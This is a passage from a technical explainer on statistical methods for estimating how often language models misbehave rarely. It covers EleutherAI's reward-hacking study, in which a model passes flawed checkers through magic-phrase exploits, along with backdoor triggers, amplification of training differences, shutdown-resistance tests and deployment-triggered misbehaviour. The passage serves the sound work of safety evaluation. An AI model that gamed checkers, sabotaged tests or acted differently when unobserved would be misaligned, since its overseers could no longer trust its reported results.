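$$w = \frac{p(r, a \mid c)}{q(r, a \mid c)}$$

Even if the judge reads only the answer, the importance weight must include the reasoning tokens, because steering changes their probabilities too. Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, so the weights will become too uneven to use unless the steering is very weak or stops early.

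One proposal for conversations with several turns is to have another model play the user and multiply the ratios from all the original model's turns. The simulated user's messages don't affect the weight because, given the same conversation so far, the simulator is equally likely to write them whichever model it is talking to. The estimate would then apply only to simulated users.

The same approach could apply to an agent whose tools respond identically to the steered and unsteered models. The evaluator would probably have to steer only a short stretch of each trajectory, near the point where the agent decides what to do. Steering only the opening won't help much if an agent works normally for 50,000 tokens and then decides to sabotage a test. If the evaluator has a natural example of the behavior, resampling from points along it could show where to steer, but the decision may come at a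 different point in other trajectories.

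## When importance sampling misses the usual route

A model may arrive at the same bad behaviour in several ways, and an evaluator's steering may bring out an unusual one. Suppose a coding model can get past a flawed checker by two routes. On route A, which it takes once in 10,000 attempts, it writes careless code that happens to pass. On route B, which it takes once in a million attempts, it notices the flaw and deliberately exploits it. The natural rate is the sum of the two, 1.01 in 10,000, and route A accounts for about 99% of it.

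The evaluator is thinking of deliberate cheating and steers the model towards it. The steered model takes route B half the time and route A only once in 100,000. If we treat each route as a single output, route B has an importance weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, and route A has a weight of 0.0001/0.00001 = 10.

In 500 samples from the steered model, the evaluator expects 250 cases of B and 0.005 cases of A. So 99.5% of the time the samples contain no cases of A, and the estimate is about 1 in a million, a hundred times too low. Nothing about the result looks wrong. The standard error calculated from the samples is only 4.5% of the estimate. The effective sample size over the hits is 250, and the largest weight is 0.4% of the total, which passes Chatterjee and Diaconis's 1% test.

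In the other 0.5% of attempts, a single A appears and adds 10/500 to the estimate, which becomes 2%, about 200 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, since the average over many attempts is 0.995 × 0.000001 + 0.005 × 0.02, or 1.01 in 10,000, which is the true value. But every individual attempt is wrong by a factor of more than 100.

Direct sampling would do better here, because the steering has made the usual route ten times rarer. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, the estimate becomes usable after about 85,000 samples from the steered model, or about 10,000 from the unaltered model. With 500 direct samples, the evaluator would probably see no hits and report an upper limit of 6 in 1,000. That limit is loose but correct, whereas the 95% interval from the steered samples excludes the true rate.

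### Borrowed reasoning as a proposal

The reward-hacking study cited earlier for its log-probabilities of prefilled openings ran into this problem with a real model. EleutherAI wanted to detect exploits during training while they were still too rare to count. If the estimated rate were so low that a whole training run would probably contain no exploits, a developer could conclude that the run was unlikely to teach the model to cheat.

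Each coding problem in the study has two checkers, one with a deliberate flaw and one without. A solution counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed checker but fails the secure one. One of the flawed checkers skips all its tests if the code contains a certain phrase, and another accepts a particular error code as a correct answer. Every problem includes a hint about the flaw, and the researchers kept only problems that DeepSeek Chat V3 had failed to solve.

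The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on examples of 14 kinds of exploit and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They then tested the checkpoints on other kinds of exploit. Reward hacking normally develops in reinforcement learning, where the model finds exploits by trial and error. Fine-tuning on examples made the setting less realistic, but it let the researchers run many more experiments and made the learning curve more predictable.

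They generated openings that lead to exploits with a method they call reasoning interpolation. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the donor, on test problems paired with exploitative solutions and no reasoning, then let it reason before answering. The donor still produced a working exploit in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed intent to exploit. Because the fine-tuning had not trained the reasoning directly, the researchers expected it to stay close to what the original model would write. They used the first few words of this reasoning as a prefill for the model under study.

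These prefills serve as importance samples. As with steering that stops early, the weight covers only the opening $z$. For a set of problems $T$ with $m_t$ attempts at problem $t$, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t} E_t(x_i)\,\frac{p(z_i\mid t)}{q(z_i\mid t)}$$

where $p$ is the model under study, $q$ is the donor, and $E_t(x_i)$ is 1 if the finished attempt $x_i$ is an exploit and 0 if not. Strictly, $q$ should allow for the fact that the researchers used only reasoning from the donor's successful exploits. On a subset of problems, they found that the correction factor lay between 0.78 and 1.24, so they left it out.

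### Estimates against measured rates

EleutherAI compared these estimates with rates measured by direct sampling, using 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints. The last column of the table shows the measured rate divided by the estimate.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | 97,000 |
| 6 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ | 60 |
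| 15 | $5.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.5\times10^{-3}$ | 90,000 |
| 25 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-2}$ | 35 |
| 44 | $1.2\times10^{-2}$ | $6.6\times10^{-2}$ | 5.5 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

(EleutherAI's own ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 imply errors ten times larger than these, but they don't match the rates printed beside them.)

At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate is 0.003 exploits per million attempts, while the measured rate is about 290 per million. The measured rate is rough because it comes from two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but that can't explain the gap. Even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 24 per million, is 8,000 times the estimate.

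The early estimates are also unstable. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. EleutherAI explains that each early estimate typically depended on one to ten successful exploits with very uneven weights.

From checkpoint 76 onwards, the estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The formula allows this because an exploit counts as 20 exploits if the model under study is 20 times more likely than the donor to write the opening before it. The researchers also generated only one to three completions for each combination of problem, checkpoint and prefix length. Dividing by the total weight of all the samples, including those without an exploit, would keep the estimate between 0 and 1, but it wouldn't correct for a missed route. In the two-route example, the estimate would still be about 1 in a million.

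The late estimates are within a factor of about four of the measured rates, which EleutherAI describes as convergence. But by then the model cheats in a third or more of its attempts, so a few dozen direct samples would give a better estimate.

Four kinds of exploit did not appear in direct sampling until at least checkpoint 25. For these, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 8.1 in 10,000 and the measured rate was 9.9 in 10,000. The two are close for such a low rate, but the measured rate corresponds to only about four exploits in 64 attempts at each of 62 problems. At checkpoint 15, the estimate had been 9 in 100 million. Direct sampling can't be used to check that earlier figure, because finding no exploits in about 4,000 attempts is compatible with any rate up to about 7.5 in 10,000.

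### Three sources of openings

The researchers compared the donor's openings with reasoning from a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, a model from a different family, and with reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request after seeing the problem and an example of a successful exploit. For each source, the table gives the average log-probability of the opening under the model at the first checkpoint, followed by the share of attempts that ended in an exploit.

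| Source | 5 words | 10 words | 45 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS donor | −15.8; 4.1% | −30.9; 4.1% | −86.9; 13.1% | −145.9; 18.6% |
| Qwen donor | −44.5; 3.8% | −60.4; 1.0% | −147.8; 7.6% | −264.9; 3.8% |
| Claude | −28.8; 0.5% | −39.0; 0.5% | −127.3; 0.9% | −327.9; 0.9% |

The GPT-OSS donor did best on both measures at every length. Five words from the Qwen donor led to exploits almost as often as five from GPT-OSS, but the model was about 3 trillion times less likely to write them. Claude's openings rarely led to exploits, although they explained the exploit in advance. The model may have abandoned Claude's reasoning because it was so unlike its own, as models often do with foreign prefills, or it may have been unable to turn Claude's plan into working code.

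The comparison with Qwen involves more than a change of model family. Qwen's reasoning usually didn't mention the exploit until halfway through or later, so the researchers had a language model find that point and started the prefill there. These prefills begin in the middle of a train of thought, which could make them look less natural at the start of a response.

### Why the estimates were too low

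To find out what the prefills had missed, EleutherAI looked at the exploits that the model had produced without a prefill. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | No such word in the reasoning | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
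| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

At checkpoints 6 and 15, most exploits were what EleutherAI calls "accidental": the model reasoned in an ordinary way and happened to end up with exploitative code. The donor's openings talk about exploiting the checker from the first few words, so they sampled deliberate exploits, while accidental ones made up most of the natural rate. At checkpoint 44, most exploits did contain such words, but the model typically reached them well into its reasoning, so a five-word opening that already mentions cheating is a poor match there too.

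Searching for a few words is a crude test, because a model could plan to return the checker's magic phrase without calling it a bypass. Also, only four exploits were available at checkpoint 6. But the trend across the three checkpoints is large, and it fits the other results: the four late-appearing kinds were generally more complicated and so harder to find by accident, and the estimates at low rates came closest for these kinds.

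The accuracy of the estimates also depends on whether the evaluator meant to count accidental exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a companion post about earlier experiments, many of the recorded "hacks" were honest but buggy solutions that passed a weak checker. The main study's primary analyses excluded two kinds of exploit that often result from poor code, but some accidental exploits evidently remained. If an evaluator cares only about deliberate cheating, these are false positives, and the estimates may be more accurate than the table suggests. Nobody has measured deliberate cheating separately, because the direct samples were counted with the same checkers. A developer worried about what reinforcement learning will reward should count both accidental and deliberate exploits, since they earn the same reward.

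### A trend that seemed to predict cheating

EleutherAI also tested whether the estimates could predict which exploits a model would learn, even if their absolute values were wrong. For each kind of exploit, they fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints against the logarithm of the checkpoint number. They used the line's slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. They ran the same test on a control model that was trained on ordinary coding and mathematics and never learned to exploit.

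This gave 16 cases, six positive (the rate passed 10%) and ten negative (it didn't). The score is the AUC, which here is the share of the 60 positive-negative pairs in which the positive case had the steeper slope.

| Latest checkpoint used | GPT-OSS donor | Qwen donor | Claude | Log-probability of example exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 12 or 14 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

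The researchers say the task that produced a perfect score so early in training was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from the control model, so a method could do well by detecting which model had been trained to exploit. Such a method would get 48 of the 60 pairings right and, by guessing, about half of the other 12, for an AUC of 0.90. The earlier result is therefore no better than a method could achieve by only telling the two models apart.

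The later score of 1.00 also required the method to rank the two exploits the trained model didn't learn below the six it did. A random ordering of the eight would have a 1 in 28 chance of doing this. The result is some evidence for the method, though EleutherAI says it can't conclude anything with confidence from two such cases. A real training run would be harder, because exploits that emerge and exploits that don't would come from the same training data, and the model might learn one that nobody was monitoring.

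The trend could plausibly be useful even when the level is inaccurate. The donor's openings track the deliberate route, which was the main route by the time exploits were common. Growth in that route would then give early warning while most exploits were still accidental.

### The same failure with a known answer

In EleutherAI's study, the true rates at the early checkpoints were uncertain. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) avoided that uncertainty by drawing 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, for each of 20 prompts. They counted the responses that matched simple patterns, such as any mention of ChatGPT. They then built proposals from system prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning, and checked how well each one recovered the known rate.

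One of the prompts asks for major social networking tools. About 5 responses in 100,000 mention ChatGPT, and in the natural example that Xun and colleagues print, the model includes it in a list under the heading of AI tools. One system prompt, used as a proposal, raised the rate to 83%. But in the example from that proposal, the model introduces itself as ChatGPT and then answers the question. Xun and colleagues measured the mismatch between the proposal's hits and the natural ones, and it implies that an accurate estimate using this proposal would take nearly 100 million samples, while direct sampling would produce its first hit after about 20,000.

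Xun and colleagues tested 4,968 proposals that showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time, using 960 samples from each to estimate the natural rate. For 1,394 of them, the required sample size given by the formula was below 960, and the median estimate was only about 7% too low. The rest mostly underestimated the rate, by more when the required sample size was larger. The best methods based on system prompts were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90.

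Fine-tuning the model on its own natural hits gave the most accurate proposals, with a typical error of a factor of four. But building them took about 4 million model runs per task, including roughly 3 million direct samples to find the hits. At the benchmark's lowest rate, 1 in 100,000, those samples would contain about 30 hits, enough to estimate the rate directly with a relative error of 18%. This kind of proposal could be useful for generating more examples, but it is a poor way to estimate the rate, because the direct samples already provide an estimate.

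### Claiming only a lower bound

If importance sampling usually errs low, an evaluator can present the result as a lower bound from the start. Chowdhury, Schwettmann, Steinhardt and Johnson of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed such a method in 2025, the propensity bound (PRBO). According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, PRBO gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion stated in ordinary language.

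For a yes-or-no behaviour on a fixed prompt, the bound follows from the fact that the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average (Jensen's inequality). With $Q$ as the proposal's hit rate, $w$ as the importance weight and $q_B$ as the distribution of the proposal's hits,

$$\ln P(B\mid c) \;\ge\; \ln Q + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_B}\big[\ln w(x)\big]$$

The evaluator estimates the right-hand side by averaging the hits' log weights. Xun and colleagues show that the gap between the two sides is $D(q_B\|p_B)$, where $p_B$ is the distribution of the target's hits. This is the divergence in the sample-size formula with the two distributions swapped. It is large when the target would rarely produce the proposal's hits.

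In the two-route example, the bound is 1 in a million, the same number as the failed estimate, but it is true that the behaviour occurs at least that often. The bound is also much steadier. One A among the 500 samples raised the ordinary estimate from 1 in a million to 2%, but it would raise the estimated bound by only about 6%, to roughly 1.06 in a million.

However, the bound stays too low even with unlimited samples. For the grudging and eager answers in the previous section, where the proposal covered both kinds well, the bound would settle at 4.4 in 100,000, less than half the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

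Chowdhury and colleagues use the bound mainly to search for prompts. They train a language model by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour in open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. According to EleutherAI, the reward compares log-probabilities under the target and a steered proposal, and a penalty keeps the prompts natural. This reward can guide the search while the behaviour is still too rare to see in ordinary samples.

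A high bound shows that a prompt is a real problem, but a low one doesn't show that a model is safe, because the proposal may have missed the usual route. EleutherAI suggests starting a similar search from its donor's openings to find ones that are more natural and more effective. But a search that stayed close to those openings would find better versions of deliberate cheating and still miss the accidental cases.

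### Signs of a missed route

An estimate is unreliable when a few samples carry most of the weight. Checking for this would have flagged EleutherAI's early results, which depended on at most ten exploits. But equal weights don't show that an estimate is reliable. In the two-route example, the 250 sampled hits all have the same weight, and none of them took the usual route.

Comparing estimates from different proposals reveals more, because all valid proposals estimate the same natural rate. If two estimates differ by far more than their standard errors, at least one has missed something. EleutherAI's estimates were generally higher with shorter prefixes, when those produced any exploits, but early checkpoints sometimes needed longer prefixes to produce any. A shorter prefix leaves more of the response to the target model, and with no prefix the method becomes direct sampling. If the estimate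 rises as the prefix gets shorter, there is reason to suspect that the longer prefixes are forcing an unusual route.

Agreement between proposals is less informative if they share an assumption. All three of EleutherAI's sources supplied reasoning about exploits, so none was likely to find the accidental route. A better set would include a quite different proposal, such as a prompt that makes the model hurried or careless. The evaluator can also combine proposals by choosing one at random for each response and calculating the importance weight from the response's average probability under all the proposals, weighted by how often each is chosen. Xun and colleagues found that a mixture of up to 16 system prompts covered more of the model's natural hits than the best single prompt, without making the sampled hits less realistic.

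Direct sampling is the most independent check. In the two-route example, 30,000 direct samples have a 95% chance of including at least one hit. If the estimate of 1 in a million were right, the chance would be 3%, so one hit would be strong evidence against it. The evaluator should also read any hits, because they may show a route that nobody thought of. EleutherAI found its accidental exploits this way.

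When a behaviour is too rare to sample directly, evaluators can test the method on a more common behaviour, or on a version of the model that misbehaves more often. Success in these tests may not carry over to the rare behaviour. EleutherAI's estimates came much closer to the measured rates late in training, but by then the model was cheating deliberately, which the prefills had been written to fit.

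Another safeguard is to mix the target model into the proposal, as Angell and colleagues do at each token. Xun and colleagues tested mixing it in for some number of opening tokens, then letting the target model write the rest. This brought every type of proposal they tried it on closer to the natural hits. For the most accurate fine-tuned proposals, it reduced the typical error from a factor of about 4 to 3.3.

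A simpler version samples some of the complete responses directly from the target. If half come from the target, no response has a weight above 2, and the evaluator needs at most about twice as many samples as with direct sampling. But the target still produces the missing route only at its natural rate. With 500 samples in the two-route example, half of them from the target, the chance of seeing an A rises from 0.5% to 2.7%, so the estimate would still be about a hundred times too low in 97% of attempts.

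## Extrapolating to rates too small to sample

Splitting and importance sampling still have to produce examples of the behaviour, and their estimates fail if the samples contain none of its most common form. Extrapolation requires no examples at the rate of interest. The evaluator measures the behaviour, or something related to it, where it is common enough to count, then fits a curve and reads off the value where the behaviour is rare. This can save a lot of sampling, but the evaluator has to assume the curve keeps its shape where they have no data.

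| Extrapolation | What the evaluator measures | What they estimate | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | Rates in blends of the target and a less safe variant | The target's own rate on a prompt | The logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line as the blend approaches the target |
| Within a model | Activations on ordinary inputs | The probability of an output that never appeared | The activations follow a simple distribution, even in its tail |
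| Across prompts | Rates on a small sample of prompts | The highest rate in a much larger set | The highest rates follow a known law, and both sets come from the same distribution |

### Blending the target with a less safe variant

Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, runs the target model and a less safe variant side by side and blends their logits at every token:

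$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the variant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the target. The method's developers used an "abliterated" variant, a copy of the target with its refusal direction removed. Angell and colleagues make the same alteration at full steering strength.

Blending logits has a different effect from averaging probabilities. Suppose the next token determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the target complies 0.1% of the time and the variant 40%. Averaging the probabilities would give 20%, but averaging the logits gives 2.5%. With blended logits, the rate therefore falls by a similar factor with each step towards the target.

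In this one-token case, the log odds of complying fall in an exactly straight line. At low rates, the odds and the rate are almost equal, so the log of the rate is nearly straight too. It bends as the rate approaches 50%, which is a good reason to leave out higher rates, as the developers do. Some curvature remains below 50%. If the variant complied half the time and the target once in a million, a line fitted to the log rates between about 1% and 33% would put the target's rate at roughly three times its true value. Fitting the log odds would avoid this error. For real answers, which have many tokens, the straight line is only an empirical finding, and the developers say it may not hold in other settings.

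### A fit with made-up numbers

The program starts at $\alpha = 0.95$ and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 rollouts at each setting, until at least half the rollouts at a setting comply. It then moves back towards the target, drawing up to 100 rollouts per setting, and stops when a setting produces no compliance. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$.

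Suppose the search stops at 0.40 and the second pass gives these counts:

| $\alpha$ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant answers in 100 | 46 | 25 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The fitted line is $\log_{10}(\text{rate}) = 1.87 - 5.46\,\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the log rate is −3.59, or about 1 in 3,900. The whole procedure takes 820 rollouts. Direct sampling with the same number of rollouts would have an 81% chance of never producing the event.

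The estimate depends heavily on the two compliant answers at 0.65. With one, the estimate would be 1 in 11,000, and with four it would be 1 in 1,400. Even if the relation is straight, chance variation in the counts gives the estimate a standard error of about a factor of 3.3. Giving more weight to the settings with more compliant answers would reduce that to about 2.2.

The stopping rule also pushes estimates up. If the true rate at some setting is 1%, a hundred rollouts contain no hits 37% of the time, in which case the program drops that setting. When the program keeps the setting, its measured rate averages 1.6%.

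### What the 30-fold saving refers to

The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the requests that the model refused in all of 100 rollouts and split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts. They then measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups using AUROC, which here is the chance that a request from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than one from the group with none.

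Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. But each blended rollout requires running both models, so the reduction in computation is probably closer to 15-fold.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. The result therefore shows that the method is good at finding which requests need attention, but not that its estimate for any one request is accurate.

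Direct sampling is also at a particular disadvantage when ranking requests. With a thousand samples each, most requests with rates around 1 in 10,000 score zero, so they tie. Extrapolation gives nearly every request a different estimate, and even inaccurate estimates can put the tied requests in the right order.

The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampler used the abliterated model as its proposal without tuning. A comparison with the tuned proposals of Angell and colleagues could give a different result.

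### When the variant fails in a different way

A more basic objection is that the variant may misbehave differently from the target. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the target insults its users. The target calls the user a buffoon once in 100,000 answers and a numbskull once in a million. The variant says "numbskull" in half its answers but "buffoon" no more often than the target does.

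As the blend moves towards the target, the numbskull insults become rarer, and the evaluator fits a line to their rate. Even a perfect fit would give a rate of 1 in a million at the target, but the true rate is 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times higher. The real curve flattens only at about $\alpha = 0.8$, where fewer than one answer in 30,000 contains an insult. With 100 rollouts per setting, the evaluator would have stopped long before reaching that setting.

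This is the same failure as in the two-route example. Extrapolation has no importance weights, so the evaluator can't check for uneven weights as a warning sign.

One possible remedy is to limit the ratio of the blend's probability for any token to the target's. With a limit of 2, a token with probability 0.001 under the target could have a probability of at most 0.002 under the blend. Training the variant to cause as many failures as possible within this limit would push it towards failures that are already fairly likely under the target. This idea is untested, and the limit is weak for long answers, because a factor of 2 at each of 100 tokens allows a factor of $2^{100}$ for the whole answer.

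### Amplifying a difference without measuring a rate

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses nearly the same formula for a different purpose. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares a model before and after some stage of training and exaggerates the change:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

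Logit Path Extrapolation interpolates between two models, while amplification extrapolates past the newer one. If training has made a bad behaviour slightly more likely, the amplified model may show it often enough for someone to notice.

In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage were harmful, compared with 1 in 30 of the amplified model's. Another experiment used a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes it repeat a hostile sentence. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of that sentence from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

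Amplification can also give early warning during training. Goodfire followed a small OLMo model through a stage of reinforcement learning that left it complying with a certain harmful request 1% of the time. After 5% of that training, the model refused in all 50,000 rollouts, but the amplified version complied in 1 out of 25.

That early figure is four times the rate the model eventually reached, so it isn't a forecast of that rate. An evaluator also can't recover the natural rate by dividing by a standard factor, because the factor varies between experiments. Amplification multiplied the rate by about 300 in the medical experiment and by 100 in the backdoor experiment. In the OLMo experiment, the rule of three implies a factor of at least about 600. Goodfire says the method is for detecting behaviour and would overestimate how common it is. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model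 Diffing* also amplifies logit differences to look for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

### Estimating an output that never appeared

Wu and Hilton investigated whether an evaluator could estimate the probability of a behaviour from a single model's internals, without finding any input that causes it. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and defined the behaviour as producing one particular token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or capital letters after "He screamed:". They drew the tokens in each input independently, so they knew the exact probability of every input.

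For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured using about 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost never produce the target token.

Their simplest extrapolation method uses the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The model outputs the token only when this gap reaches zero. The evaluator measures the gap on ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution and calculates the probability of reaching zero. Suppose the average gap is −10 and the standard deviation is 2. Zero is then five standard deviations above the average, which gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be nearly ten times higher. Any departure from a normal distribution in the tail could cause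 a larger error.

A more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activation vector into two parts. One part, $\mathbf{a}$, lies along a direction that favours the target token, and the other, $\mathbf{b}$, is the remainder. The method then combines the $\mathbf{a}$ from every run with the $\mathbf{b}$ from every run:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{b}^{(j)} \text{ produces the target token}\big\}$$

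This makes about 4.3 billion synthetic activations from 65,536 real ones. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in the required way once in 10,000 runs. The evaluator would expect six or seven real activations with each unusual part, but probably none with both. Combining the parts gives about 43 synthetic activations with both, so the estimated rate is 1 in 100 million.

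That estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. They are chosen to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, but mixing values from different draws would produce impossible pairs such as $x = 0$ with $x^2 = 1$. Parts of an activation can likewise be uncorrelated but still dependent.

### How activation extrapolation compared

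In Wu and Hilton's tests, both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition. The normal-distribution method did worse still, hardly better than guessing one well-chosen probability for every token. Wu and Hilton also use that constant guess's score as the score for direct sampling, because nearly all of direct sampling's estimates would be zero.

Their scoring was lenient because they adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. They needed the adjustment because many estimates were zero, which the scoring formula can't handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that an evaluator in practice wouldn't have these true probabilities. The score also penalizes low estimates more than high ones. The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one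 ten times too high.

Despite the results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did this work, remains more interested in extrapolating from activations. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. Treating the hash as random instead gives an estimate of about 1 in $2^{256}$. A model that misbehaves only when it sees some signal of real deployment could pose a similar problem if evaluators can't identify the signal.

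*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate the rarest outputs, apparently because its independence assumption is false. The paper's method instead fits a distribution to the activations and splits the rare event into stages, as described earlier. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method relies on the fitted distribution of activations, so its estimates can be only as good as that fit.

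Always outputting a particular token on certain inputs is a much simpler behaviour than sabotage or giving a harmful answer. Wu and Hilton say that a developer could simply filter out a dangerous single token. They suggest that a judge could reduce a complex behaviour to a single token, for example by having another model read code and end its reply with "YES" if the code contains bugs. The extrapolation would then also have to cover the judge's activations.

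The methods described earlier for whole responses, including those of Dorman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, sample text, so they don't show whether activation extrapolation would work on long outputs.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries. For each query in a small evaluation set, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the share of sampled outputs that show the behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one among the queries in a much larger deployment.

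They rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values such as the highest flood in a century. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

If $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the Gumbel assumption implies that for large $n$

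$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

The evaluator estimates $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law, where $Q_p(n)$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query in $n$:

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, the left-hand side shrinks as $n$ grows, and the worst query gets worse. (The paper prints one line of this derivation with the sign of $b$ reversed.)

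Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 is above 1 in 1,000. A tenfold increase in $n$ has reduced $-\log_{10} Q_p$ from 4 to 3, a fall of a quarter. By the power law, every further tenfold increase reduces it by another quarter:

| Queries | $-\log_{10} Q_p$ | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 (measured) | 0.01% |
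| 1,000 | 3 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts. If the same curve describes all the queries, answering each one once would produce about 0.8 cases in total on average, with a 54% chance of at least one.

A small error in the evaluation can change the forecast a lot. If the value at one query in 1,000 were really 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. That value comes from about one query in the evaluation set, so an error of this size is quite likely.

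### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

The Gumbel method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Since 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten, a few very bad ones must account for much of the average error. Larger evaluation sets reduced that error from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

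Another test was to forecast how often a query's chance of producing the behaviour would exceed a high threshold, such as 50%, when almost no queries in the evaluation set had exceeded it. The Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average. The log-normal forecasts were off by factors in the thousands, because a modest error in the height of the tail becomes a huge error in how often queries exceed the threshold.

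Forecasts were more accurate for simple tests of misaligned behaviour, such as two-option questions about whether to resist a shutdown. These tests varied the system prompt, which tells the model what role to play. The average error for the worst system prompt was about 15%, but it was about 55% in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned option more likely than the alternative. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

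### The fixed-sentence shortcut

For most of the chemical and biological forecasts, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence containing the dangerous information and calculated the probability that the model would output exactly that sentence. This took less computation than estimating the probability of any harmful answer, because it needs only one pass through the model. But it leaves out every other wording of the same information, so the result can be far below the true rate of harmful answers. A query that makes the chosen sentence more likely also may not make other harmful wordings more likely.

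Some tests used the probability of a single key word, given the preceding words of the sentence. This probability is higher than that of the whole sentence and takes no more compute to calculate, but it assumes the model has already written the preceding words, which is equivalent to prefilling the start of the answer.

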